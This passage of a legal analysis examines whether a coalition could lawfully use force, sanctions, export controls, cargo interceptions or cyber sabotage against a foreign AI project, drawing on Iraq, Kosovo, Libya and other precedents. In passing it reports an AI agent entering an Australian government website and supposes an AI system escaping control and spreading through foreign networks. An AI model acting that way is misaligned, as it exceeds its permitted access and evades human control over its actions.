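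This was the weakest step in the British argument. Goldsmith had said that the Council must assess a breach, and Blair had told his cabinet on 6 March that it was for the Council to determine whether Iraq was cooperating. Nine days later Blair made that determination himself. Goldsmith could answer that Blair was only applying the Council's own definition of a breach, but that would make the British position hardly different in practice from the American one.

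Other British lawyers disagreed publicly. Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy published an opinion that an attack without a new resolution would violate international law, according to MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq* (2003). Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned over the decision to go to war. Bindman writes in *Tony Blair and the Iraq war* that the later publication of her resignation letter increased pressure on the government to release Goldsmith's advice.

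### The Dutch and British inquiries

The Netherlands supported the invasion politically but sent no troops to take part in it. In January 2010 an independent Dutch committee, chaired by the former Supreme Court president Willibrord Davids, found that the invasion had no adequate mandate in international law. It held that resolution 1441 could not reasonably be read as letting individual states use force to make Iraq comply. The prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, at first resisted this finding but later accepted that a more adequate legal mandate would have been needed.

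The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, reported in July 2016 and declined to say whether the invasion was legal, because only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could decide that. It criticised how the government had reached its legal position, in circumstances Chilcot called "far from satisfactory". It could not establish on what grounds Blair had concluded that Iraq was in further breach. It found that ministers should have examined that question using formal advice, and that the cabinet should have been told of the legal uncertainties before it endorsed the war.

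Chilcot's report did not find that the war was illegal, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The Dutch committee did reach a legal conclusion, but it was not a court, and its finding binds no other state. No international court has ruled on the invasion. On the evidence, the Dutch committee was right, because Resolution 1441 left room for argument and a state needs more than an arguable case to override the ban on force.

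### What this means for a breached AI inspection regime

Suppose the Council ordered a country to admit inspectors to its data centres, and the country hid a large computing cluster. Another government might call this a material breach and claim a right to bomb the cluster. The Iraq case suggests that this government could not use the revival argument, because there would be no earlier authorisation of force to revive.

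The American and British case relied on facts that an AI dispute would probably lack. Iraq had invaded and annexed Kuwait, and the Council had expressly authorised force in response. A coalition had fought a war under that authorisation, and Iraq had accepted disarmament as a condition of the ceasefire. An AI inspection regime would more likely begin in peacetime, with an Article 41 order or a treaty, so a breach would not revive an earlier authorisation to use force.

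The argument would have a real basis if the Council had authorised force against an AI project and then suspended that authorisation in return for inspections. To prevent a dispute like the one over Iraq, the drafters would need to say that the authorisation had ended, not just been suspended, and that only a new Council decision could restore it. If they wanted an authorisation that could return without a new decision, they should say who judges a breach and how serious it must be.

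The seriousness of a breach would matter especially for AI, because developers have ordinary reasons to withhold information. Under a clause copied from resolution 1441, a company that refused to show inspectors its trade secrets might put its country in material breach even if it had trained nothing dangerous. The legal case for invading Iraq likewise depended on a failure to cooperate, and did not strictly require that Iraq still had banned weapons. American-led search teams found no stockpiles after the invasion.

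Goldsmith advised that, even under a revived authorisation, force had to be necessary and proportionate to enforcing the ceasefire terms, and that regime change could not be an objective. In an AI case, the equivalent of enforcing those terms would be stopping the prohibited training or restoring the inspectors' access.

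## What do Kosovo, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State show?

The revival argument works only if the Council has authorised force before, so a coalition acting against an AI project would probably need other precedents. Lawyers cite cases in which states used force to enforce a Council demand, won the Council's support afterwards, or stretched a limited permission. None of them establishes that the Council can authorise force without saying so, although some show that its support can make a doubtful operation easier to defend. All of them concerned wars or terrorism, so applying them to AI is an inference.

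| Resolution | Vote | Wording closest to a permission | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 688 (1991), Iraq | 10 to 3, 2 abstaining | Insists on access for humanitarian organisations | Western troops entered the north, and Western aircraft patrolled no-fly zones |
| 788 (1992), Liberia | Unanimous | Commends the West African states' efforts | A West African force had been fighting since 1990 |
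| 1199 (1998), Kosovo | 14 to 0, 1 abstaining | The Council will "consider further action" | NATO threatened air strikes |
| 1203 (1998), Kosovo | 13 to 0, 2 abstaining | Emergency action may be needed to protect monitors | NATO bombed Yugoslavia five months later |
| 1244 (1999), Kosovo | 14 to 0, 1 abstaining | Authorises a security force after the war | NATO-led troops entered Kosovo |
| 1973 (2011), Libya | 10 to 0, 5 abstaining | Authorises "all necessary measures" to protect civilians | A NATO-led air campaign continued until the government fell |
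| 2249 (2015), Islamic State | Unanimous | "Calls upon" states to take "all necessary measures" | More states bombed the group in Syria |
| 2803 (2025), Gaza | 13 to 0, 2 abstaining | Authorises a stabilisation force to use "all necessary measures" | Governments disagreed about whether the force should disarm Hamas |

### Force to back up a demand

#### Northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's army crushed a Kurdish uprising and huge numbers of people fled towards Turkey and Iran. In resolution 688 (1991), the UN Security Council condemned the repression, said its consequences threatened peace in the region, and demanded that it stop. The resolution does not cite Chapter VII, and its preamble recalls Article 2(7) on domestic jurisdiction. The Council asked other states only to contribute to the relief effort.

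Later that April, American, British and French troops entered northern Iraq to create a safe area for the Kurds. The three governments also banned Iraqi aircraft from the north and, from August 1992, the south. American and British patrols continued until 2003. Vinuesa (2009), in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, notes that Washington and London claimed authority under the ceasefire resolution, and that supporters also described the operation as humanitarian intervention or as implicitly authorised by resolution 688. Russia and China replied that any further force needed a new authorisation.

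The best argument for an implied authorisation is that relief workers could not safely reach people whom the army was attacking, so a Council that insisted on access must have wanted somebody to protect them. But a British Foreign Office lawyer told a parliamentary committee in 1992 that resolution 688 had not specifically mandated the intervention, and relied instead on a customary right of humanitarian intervention. The vote also counts against the argument. The resolution passed with one vote more than the minimum, and China, which could have vetoed it, abstained, so an express permission to send troops might well have failed.

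#### Kosovo before the bombing

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, within the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, where government forces were fighting ethnic Albanian separatists in 1998. In resolution 1199, adopted that September, the Security Council found a threat to regional peace, cited Chapter VII and demanded that Yugoslavia withdraw the units it was using against civilians. The Council decided to consider additional measures itself if Yugoslavia did not comply (United Nations, *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire*, 1998). Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said before voting for the resolution that the Council was not introducing force or sanctions at that stage. The news agency IPS (1998) reported the next day that both supporters and critics of military action thought the text helped their case.

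In October Yugoslavia agreed to admit monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and to allow NATO surveillance flights. The Council endorsed these agreements in resolution 1203 and demanded full compliance. The resolution came closest to mentioning force where it affirmed that emergency action might be needed to keep the monitors safe. China said after the vote that the sponsors had accepted its request to delete elements authorising force or the threat of it, according to the United Nations (1998). That deletion makes it hard to read the resolution as implicitly authorising force.

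NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999. Kofi Annan said the same day that the UN Security Council should be involved in any decision to use force (United Nations, *Secretary-General Deeply Regrets Yugoslav Rejection of Political Settlement*, 1999).

The Council debated the campaign two days later, and the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999) shows how much NATO governments' justifications differed. The Netherlands came closest to claiming implied authorisation, saying that the action "followed directly from resolution 1203" and Yugoslavia's failure to comply. France called it a response to broken obligations. The United Kingdom defended it as an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe, a justification that would not depend on the Council's permission. The United States said the fighting had by then driven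 more than 250,000 people from their homes, about one in ten of Kosovo's population. Slovenia also defended the bombing, but its ambassador said he would have preferred the Council's authorisation, which implies that he did not think NATO had it.

Under the Dutch argument, any Chapter VII demand could be read as authorising force. Permanent members that opposed a war would then have reason to veto the demand as well, and the Council would lose a way of pressing governments without using force. The argument also does not account for the end of resolution 1199, where the Council reserved the next decision for itself.

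In 2000 an independent international commission called the Kosovo intervention illegal but legitimate. *Five Fundamental International Law Approaches to the Legality of a Syria Intervention* (Anderson, 2013) explains that this formula appealed to lawyers who otherwise insist on the Charter's text because it let them admit that the law prohibited the bombing while denying that the law should decide the matter. This may be a sound moral position, but it abandons the claim that the Security Council authorised the intervention.

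### Approval after the fact

#### Liberia

In August 1990 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent a Nigerian-led force into Liberia's civil war without Security Council authorisation. The force was soon fighting one of the rebel factions. More than two years later, in resolution 788, the Council commended ECOWAS, condemned attacks on its troops and imposed an arms embargo on Liberia that exempted those troops.

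This is the strongest case for approval after the fact. Article 53 of the Charter bars regional organisations from enforcement action "without the authorization of the Security Council", but does not say that the authorisation must come first. The Council knew the force was fighting, supported it, and later sent UN observers to work alongside it.

However, Vinuesa holds that authorisation must come before enforcement, and the Liberian case does not clearly show otherwise. ECOWAS called its troops peacekeepers and did not ask for authorisation, and its defenders also cited an invitation from Liberia's president. The Council never said which explanation it accepted. In 1997 it authorised ECOWAS to enforce an oil and arms embargo on Sierra Leone, where the organisation had already intervened. Some lawyers treat that resolution as retroactive authorisation too, although Sierra Leone's elected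 president had consented to the intervention.

A rule that allowed later approval would also encourage states to attack first and seek votes afterwards. The Council would then vote with foreign troops already in place, and members might support the operation only because withdrawal looked worse.

#### The defeated draft on Kosovo

On 26 March 1999, Russia, Belarus and India asked the Security Council to demand an immediate end to the NATO bombing. Their draft resolution called the bombing a flagrant violation of the Charter and a threat to international peace. Only Russia, China and Namibia voted for the draft, and the other twelve members voted against it. Those twelve included Malaysia and Bahrain (IPS, *UN Rejects Russian Plea for End to Attack on Yugoslavia*, 1999), so NATO had support from outside the alliance.

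The Security Council's failure to condemn an attack is not the same as authorising it, because seven members or a single permanent member can block a condemnation but cannot pass an authorisation. If it were, a permanent member could authorise its own war by vetoing a resolution that condemned it.

The Kosovo draft would have failed even without a veto, so its defeat is better evidence of political support for NATO than the defeat of most drafts. But members rejected it for reasons that had little to do with NATO's legal authority. Slovenia and Argentina objected that it ignored Yugoslavia's conduct and the earlier resolutions, and the United Kingdom said that adopting it would signal to President Slobodan Milošević that there was no check on his repression. A government could agree with these objections and still think the bombing illegal. Vinuesa adds that Russia and China would have vetoed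 an authorisation, so the fact that the Council did not authorise the bombing offsets the fact that it did not condemn it.

#### Resolution 1244

The bombing ended in June 1999 after Yugoslavia accepted a peace plan. In resolution 1244, the Council authorised an international security force for Kosovo and set up a UN administration there. Some lawyers read the resolution as approving the air campaign after the fact, because the Council built on the campaign's results and neither Russia nor China vetoed the text.

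But resolution 1244 authorised only what came after the bombing. Both governments had called the bombing a flagrant violation of international law during the Council's discussions, and China was willing to abstain because Yugoslavia had consented to the peace plan. Vinuesa interprets the vote as a political compromise that sets no solid precedent for unauthorised interventions. The Council did something similar in May 2003, when it recognised the duties and powers of the United States and the United Kingdom as occupying powers in Iraq. By then Iraq was occupied, and the Council had to deal with that whether or not the invasion was lawful.

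### Express permission in Libya and Gaza

#### Libya

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on rebel-held Benghazi. The Arab League asked for a no-fly zone, and on 17 March the Council adopted resolution 1973 under Chapter VII. The resolution authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and civilian areas under threat of attack, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

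American, French and British forces began attacking two days later, and NATO then took command. The campaign went well beyond stopping the advance on Benghazi. NATO aircraft struck command centres and government forces around the country while the rebels advanced, and France armed some rebels. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote jointly that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. Rebels captured and killed him in October. The Council then voted unanimously to end the authorisation, so the question of a reverse veto did not arise.

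NATO's defenders had a serious argument that protecting civilians might have required it to keep bombing until Gaddafi could no longer attack them, if he would otherwise resume his attacks whenever the bombing stopped. The threat to civilians came from the government itself, and the Council had excluded an occupation but not attacks on the army. But the Council had authorised the protection of civilians, not the defeat of one side in a civil war. Much of the bombing probably fell within that authorisation, especially where government forces were shelling towns. Support for rebel offensives against places where civilians faced no threat from the government is much harder to fit within it.

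The dispute affected later votes. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a draft condemning repression in Syria, although it would not have authorised force or imposed immediate sanctions. Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from events in Libya. South Africa, which had voted for resolution 1973, abstained and said that some states had abused recent resolutions. Anderson argues that NATO's apparent overreach "almost certainly" made Russia and China less willing to authorise intervention. Russia also had an ally and a naval base to protect in Syria, so it might have used its veto anyway. South Africa had no comparable stake, so its change of position is better evidence that the intervening states lost support over Libya.

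#### Gaza

The Council adopted resolution 2803 on 17 November 2025, after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas based on a plan by President Trump. It welcomed a "Board of Peace" as a transitional administration for Gaza and authorised states to set up an international stabilisation force with the Board. Russia and China abstained. They complained, among other things, that the text left the Board's structure and powers unclear.

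The resolution does not cite Chapter VII, but it finds that the situation in Gaza threatens regional peace and the security of neighbouring states, and it expressly authorises the force to use "all necessary measures". The better view is that the Council was using its Chapter VII powers, since its finding is close to the wording of Article 39 and "all necessary measures" is its standard formula for permitting force. The omission of Chapter VII therefore matters much less than the missing authorisation in the Kosovo resolutions.

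Governments have disagreed more about what the mandate covers. It includes ensuring that Gaza is demilitarised and that armed groups' weapons are permanently decommissioned. Israel expected the force to see that Hamas disarmed. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said in November 2025 that his country was ready to contribute troops but that disarming Hamas was not their job. Pakistan was free to take this position, but a force made up entirely of contributors who took it could not carry out the whole mandate.

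The charter of the Board of Peace, which the United States and other founding members signed in January 2026, does not mention Gaza and gives the Board a role in conflicts generally. France declined to join, partly because the charter went beyond the Gaza plan. Resolution 2803 gives the Board no authority for that wider role, since the Security Council welcomed it as an administration for Gaza and authorised its presence there only until the end of 2027. If the Council relied on an outside body to inspect AI projects, it would need to define that body's functions in the resolution rather than leave them to a charter that the body's members could write later.

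### Islamic State and deliberate ambiguity

By 2014 the armed group Islamic State controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria. Iraq had asked for foreign help, but Syria's government had not invited the American-led coalition that was bombing the group there. The United States and some allies argued that they had a right of self-defence against the group because Syria was unwilling or unable to stop it. Many governments did not accept this argument. Russia began its own air strikes in 2015 at Syria's invitation.

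In November 2015, a week after Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 2249, which France had drafted. The Council described the group as an unprecedented threat to international peace and called upon states to take "all necessary measures" against it, in compliance with international law. The resolution does not cite Chapter VII or "authorise" force, so the United States and Russia could both vote for it without accepting each other's legal claims.

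The text still seems to have mattered, because governments that doubted the legality of bombing in Syria could now point to the Council's unanimous support. The British prime minister, David Cameron, cited the text when he asked Parliament to extend air strikes from Iraq to Syria, which Parliament approved in December. The Dutch government, which had also confined its strikes to Iraq, did the same early in 2016. The Paris attacks and French requests for help probably influenced both decisions too.

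### Can the Council condone force without authorising it?

Monica Hakimi, an American international lawyer, argues that the Council can change an operation's legal position without authorising it. In her account, the law on force consists of both general rules and decisions about particular cases. States sometimes bring the Council an operation that the general rules do not clearly permit, and the Council condones it on the facts of that case. Because the Council's authority carries legal weight, its support makes the operation lawful, or at least harder to challenge, without creating a rule for later cases.

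Johnstone agrees that the Council's support has legal significance, but he sees it as endorsing a disputed interpretation of a general rule, as a court's decision in a single case can. He reads resolution 2249 as having condoned the American claim of self-defence and the Russian claim of invitation, both of which were open to challenge.

Hakimi and Johnstone also disagree about Mali. France sent troops there in January 2013 to stop an advance by jihadist groups, after the Council had authorised only an African-led force. The interim president, Dioncounda Traoré, had invited France, but he did not control much of the country, and the law is unclear about whether such a leader can consent. The Council had already backed him as Mali's leader, which Hakimi thinks settled a fact that France needed for its claim of consent. Johnstone replies that it also settled a point of law, perhaps moving the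 test for consent away from control of territory and towards legitimacy. He thinks the Council may also have implicitly authorised the French operation. Hakimi objects that the Council would then have had little reason to authorise French forces expressly three months later. Johnstone suggests that France may have wanted express authority specifically to support the new UN peace operation.

Johnstone's account fits Mali and resolution 2249 better than Hakimi's does, because the intervening states had general legal claims that the Council could strengthen. Hakimi's fits Liberia better, and Johnstone concedes that this case is harder to explain in his terms because the Council never mentioned the president's consent. Neither writer treats supportive speeches as equal to a Council decision. After the United States struck a Syrian airbase in April 2017 in response to a chemical attack, most Council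 members expressed support or understanding. Hakimi leaves open whether that was enough to affect the strike's legality, while Johnstone says the Council as a body never condoned the strike.

Lobel and Ratner defend the strict view that none of this matters unless the Council has clearly authorised force. That view is the safer guide when force has no other legal basis, but it is less complete when a state already has a plausible claim of consent or self-defence, because the Council can then resolve a doubt about that claim without giving a new permission. Seeking informal support does not avoid the risk of a veto either, because the Council adopts presidential statements by consensus and any of its fifteen members can block one.

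### What a coalition against an AI project could claim

Suppose the Council found that a country's AI project threatened the peace and demanded that its government stop training. If the government refused, the finding and the demand would not by themselves authorise a coalition to bomb the data centre. NATO lacked authorisation to bomb Yugoslavia, even though the Council had identified a threat to the peace and the government had defied its demands.

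The coalition would also find it harder than NATO did to argue that it was preventing a humanitarian catastrophe. In Kosovo, governments could already count the refugees. A training run might lead to something worse, but the coalition would be relying on a forecast. Its argument would be closer to the one Britain made in 1999 if the system were already killing people or disabling hospitals, although most governments would still reject a right to intervene on humanitarian grounds without the Council's authorization.

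The precedents on condoned force could help in narrower cases. If two rival governments claimed to represent the country and one invited the coalition to close the data centre, the Council's recognition of that government would strengthen the claim of consent, as in Mali. Resolution 2249 would be a closer precedent if a criminal group were running a stolen model from territory that no government controlled. No member of the Council wanted to protect Islamic State, whereas a licensed company with its government's support would have at least one state to defend it, possibly a permanent member of the Council.

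Resolution 1244 suggests that if the Council later sent inspectors to the bombed site, it would only be dealing with the aftermath of the attack, though the coalition might present this as approval. To show approval, the coalition would need a text that commended the operation itself, as resolution 788 did for ECOWAS. Even then, the legality of the original strike would remain in dispute.

An express authorisation would avoid most of these problems, but the coalition would have reason to stay well within its terms. Controls on AI would need repeated Council votes, for example to renew inspectors' mandates or change a compute threshold. If the coalition were authorised to stop training at one facility and used that authority to overthrow the government, it could lose the votes it needed to control the next project.

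## What can a coalition do without using force?

A coalition without Security Council authorisation can still refuse to supply a foreign AI project, freeze its money and intercept some of its cargo. The legality of each measure depends mainly on whether it breaks a duty that the coalition's members owe the target state. An unfriendly act that breaks no such duty is called retorsion and needs no legal justification. To excuse a measure that does break one, a coalition would most likely plead countermeasures or necessity.

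### Export controls

No general rule obliges one state to trade with another. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit, unless a treaty or some other specific duty prevents it. The US embargo on Nicaragua therefore did not violate the customary ban on intervention, although it did violate a friendship treaty between the two countries.

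The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022. Almost every high-end chip had some connection to American technology, so the restrictions also cut off supplies from foreign manufacturers, as *United States Announces Export Controls* explains. But Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries.

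In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

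BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. At the same time, BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that it had never enforced.

Export controls are easiest to defend when they stop American companies from shipping American goods. They are more open to challenge when they bind a Malaysian company that already owns AI chips and rents them to a Chinese customer, because a state normally needs a real link to the people or conduct it regulates. The United States bases its claim to such a link on the origin of the technology. It made a similar claim in 1982, when it tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.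 European governments rejected the claim, and the United States withdrew the restrictions within months.

The new rule may also be vulnerable in American courts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. A coalition could avoid much of the dispute over foreign companies if each supplier's own government adopted the controls.

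### The security exception in trade law

The main treaty obstacle to a chip embargo is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). China complained to the WTO about the American controls in December 2022. The complaint has not gone to a panel, and the Office of the US Trade Representative lists it as pending.

Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers China's case against American export controls stronger than long-held assumptions about such controls suggest. Article I of the GATT requires equal treatment of other members' trade, and Article XI generally prohibits export bans and restrictive licensing. China says that American officials usually refuse licences for the Chinese companies on their restricted list, but presume approval for some exports to other countries.

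In its defence, the United States invokes Article XXI of the GATT, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies.

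WTO panels have not accepted that a government alone can decide whether an emergency justifies its trade restrictions. In 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit trade, a panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed and whether the government had acted in good faith. Russia won because there plainly was an emergency. According to the Canadian Bar Association, the panel defined the term broadly enough to include "heightened tension or crisis". In 2022, however, panels ruled against the United States over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong, because the United States had not shown that an emergency existed. In the Hong Kong case, the panel looked for a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states.

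Kim (2025), writing mainly about American chip subsidies, reads the panels as limiting the exception to war or a complete severance of relations. That reading seems too strict, since a near-breakdown in relations falls short of a complete severance. Jaffe thinks the United States would do better to rely on the clause about military supplies, because the Chinese military has reportedly obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. But no panel has decided how far that clause covers goods with civilian uses, and Jaffe calls the dispute as a whole "a close call".

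A coalition that feared an AI accident more than a foreign army would find the military clause harder to use. It could instead use Article XX of the GATT, which allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. Governments that let their own companies train similar models would struggle to meet that condition. A Security Council embargo would avoid the problem, because Article XXI also covers action a member takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter (text reproduced by the Jean Monnet Program, 2025).

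Even if China won before a WTO panel, it might gain little. The WTO reported that all seven seats on its appeals body were vacant at the end of 2022. A government that loses can therefore block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case, as the United States did with the 2022 rulings.

### Asset freezes and other sanctions

A government can usually freeze a foreign AI company's assets in its territory under domestic law. It needs a justification under international law if the freeze breaks a treaty, such as one that promises fair treatment to investors from the company's home country. In 2023 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated a 1955 treaty with Iran through its measures against Iranian companies' assets.

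State property has more protection. Customary law shields a foreign central bank's assets from court orders, though lawyers disagree about whether it also prevents a government from freezing them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a coalition of Western states froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves. Lawyers who thought this broke Russia's immunity could still defend it as a response to an unlawful invasion. A coalition that froze a country's reserves because of a training run would have no comparable violation to cite.

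China and many developing countries object to unilateral sanctions in general, and the General Assembly regularly adopts resolutions against them. Their best argument is that severe economic pressure can coerce a government as effectively as a military threat. The resolutions are not binding, and the Nicaragua judgment is strong authority against the view that international law generally prohibits such sanctions. But the Court also said that states may freely choose their economic systems, so sanctions designed to make a country abandon AI altogether would be harder to defend than a refusal to sell it chips.

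### Countermeasures

A coalition that breaks a duty it owes the target may be able to justify the breach as a countermeasure, a response to the target's own unlawful act. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law.

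| Condition | Effect on an AI coalition |
|---|---|
| Prior breach (Article 49) | The target state must have broken an international obligation. Misconduct by a company is not enough. |
| Purpose (Article 49) | The measure must aim to make the target comply. The coalition could not use it as punishment or to help its own AI industry. |
| Reversibility (Article 49) | As far as possible, the coalition must be able to resume the duty it suspended. A freeze fits this better than destroying a model. |
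| No force (Article 50) | The coalition could not bomb a data centre or threaten to. It must also respect fundamental human rights. |
| Proportionality (Article 51) | The measure must be commensurate with the injury. |
| Warning (Article 52) | The coalition must first call on the target to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it urgently needs to preserve its rights. |
| Termination (Article 53) | The coalition must stop once the target has complied. |

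The first condition is the main obstacle, because no general rule of international law forbids a state from training a frontier model or letting a company do so. A coalition might rely on the duty not to let one's territory be used to harm other states, which the International Court of Justice recognised in 1949 after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. On this argument, a government would breach this duty if it knew a developer was about to release dangerous agents and did nothing, even if the developer was a private company.

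A coalition that acts before any harm occurs will usually have no breach to respond to. Under Article 14 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. The International Court of Justice applied the same principle to the duty to prevent genocide in 2007. The coalition might argue instead that the target had already broken a separate duty to assess the risk, since the Court requires states to carry out an environmental assessment before some activities that could damage a neighbour. No court has extended that duty to AI training.

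In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website. Under these rules, Australia could have taken countermeasures against the United States only if the US government had itself broken a duty, for instance by learning of the intrusion and letting it continue.

A specific rule would make a breach much easier to identify. A state would be in breach if it exceeded a training cap in a treaty it had joined, or if it defied a binding Council order. Without such a rule, a coalition that broke its own duties because it wrongly believed the target had broken the law would be responsible for that breach.

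It is also uncertain which states may respond to a violation. Some obligations are owed to the international community as a whole, and under Article 48 any state can demand that a state violating them stop. In Article 54, the Commission left open whether states that are not directly injured may also take countermeasures, because it found too little state practice to settle the question. The sanctions on Russia have since strengthened the case that they may. But governments remain divided over cyber operations. In 2019, Estonia said that other states could take countermeasures to support a victim, while France said they could not. The safest course for a coalition would be to leave any countermeasures to the injured state and limit other members to lawful pressure such as export controls.

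### The plea of necessity

A state can plead necessity even if the target has done nothing wrong, so a coalition may want to invoke it against a training run that is lawful but dangerous. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

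The Commission's best-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off south-west England in 1967, outside British waters. After other attempts to limit the spill failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. But the danger was already visible, and the ship was beyond saving.

The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning its part of a dam project with Slovakia. The Court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with them. It added that a danger far in the future could still be imminent if, at the relevant time, it was certain and inevitable.

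A coalition pleading necessity would find it hard to show that a training run posed a grave and imminent peril while experts disagree about whether the resulting system would escape control. It would have a better case if an AI system were already spreading through foreign networks and the only way to stop it was to interfere briefly with servers in another country. Even then, a coalition member that was racing to build similar systems might be unable to plead necessity because it had contributed to the peril. Necessity could not justify bombing a working data centre, because under Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility, none of the excuses in the articles covers a breach of a peremptory norm.

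### Intercepting shipments

On the high seas, a ship is generally subject only to its flag state, the state where it is registered. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, foreign warships may board it without that state's consent on a few grounds, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, or a lack of nationality, but carrying AI chips is not one of them.

In December 2002, Spanish forces acting on American intelligence boarded the *So San* in the Arabian Sea. The boarding was probably lawful because the ship flew no flag and had obscured its name. The forces found fifteen Scud missiles under sacks of cement. The missiles were on their way from North Korea to Yemen, which said it had bought them lawfully. The United States let the ship go because no rule prohibited the sale. Having grounds to board the ship did not give anyone the right to keep its cargo.

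The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched five months later, relies on powers that its participants, now more than 100 states, already have. A participant can search ships in its own ports, board ships that fly its flag, and consider letting others board them. The United States has also signed boarding agreements with major shipping registries. In its agreement, Liberia consented in advance to American officers boarding a suspect ship if Liberia does not respond to a request within two hours.

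Cooperation of this kind worked in October 2003, when the German owner of the *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where officials removed the parts. A coalition could use the same method for AI chips, but it would need new agreements, since the existing ones cover weapons of mass destruction and related materials. Its members would also need laws that let their customs officers keep the chips. Otherwise they could find that they had no right to seize the cargo, as the Americans did with the *So San*.

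Smugglers could avoid the ships, because chips are light enough to send by air. A state can order a civil aircraft in its airspace to land, but it has no general right to divert a foreign one over the high seas. International law also prohibits using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

### Cyber sabotage

Three rules could make cyber sabotage unlawful: the ban on force, the ban on intervention, and respect for territorial sovereignty.

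Most governments decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of conventional weapons. Stuxnet, a piece of malware discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial guide to the law of cyber warfare, records that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was also an armed attack, the graver category that permits self-defence. An August 2026 opinion piece in The National classifies Stuxnet as an armed attack.

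Governments have not agreed on when a cyber operation counts as force. A UN working group finished five years of talks in July 2025 without defining a threshold, and The National reports that a sentence meant to clarify it was removed after objections. France has said that an operation without physical effects might count as force in some circumstances. If a government wiped out a costly training run but left the machines working, some states might therefore still treat that as force.

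An operation counts as intervention if it coerces the target state on a matter that the state may decide freely. Economic and technological policy would normally be such a matter, so the dispute is likely to be about coercion. An operation that disables a national laboratory until the government stops its AI programme looks coercive. One that secretly slows a private company's work is harder to classify, because the government may not know that anyone is trying to influence it.

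Sovereignty is the most disputed of the three. France and the Netherlands treat it as a rule that a cyber operation can violate even without coercion. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that current international law contained no such specific rule for cyber operations. This disagreement could be decisive for a coalition, because most sabotage of AI software would cause no physical damage.

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They conclude that China's work is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not rely on self-defence. They also conclude that in most cases that work is not a prohibited intervention, so the United States would have no prior breach to justify countermeasures.

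Corn and Jensen conclude that some sabotage could be lawful without a legal excuse. They think corrupting data would probably not be a use of force, and would be intervention only if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected right. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and suggest that carefully designed operations could avoid breaking any rule. They say they are not recommending such operations.

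The reasoning on force and countermeasures is persuasive, but the conclusion that sabotage could be lawful depends on two contested points. The first is that sovereignty is not a separate rule. The conclusion would fail for any government that treats it as one, because altering data on another country's servers could readily violate that rule. The second is a narrow reading of coercion. A state that corrupts a rival's data to stop it from becoming an AI leader is at least trying to take a policy choice away from that rival.

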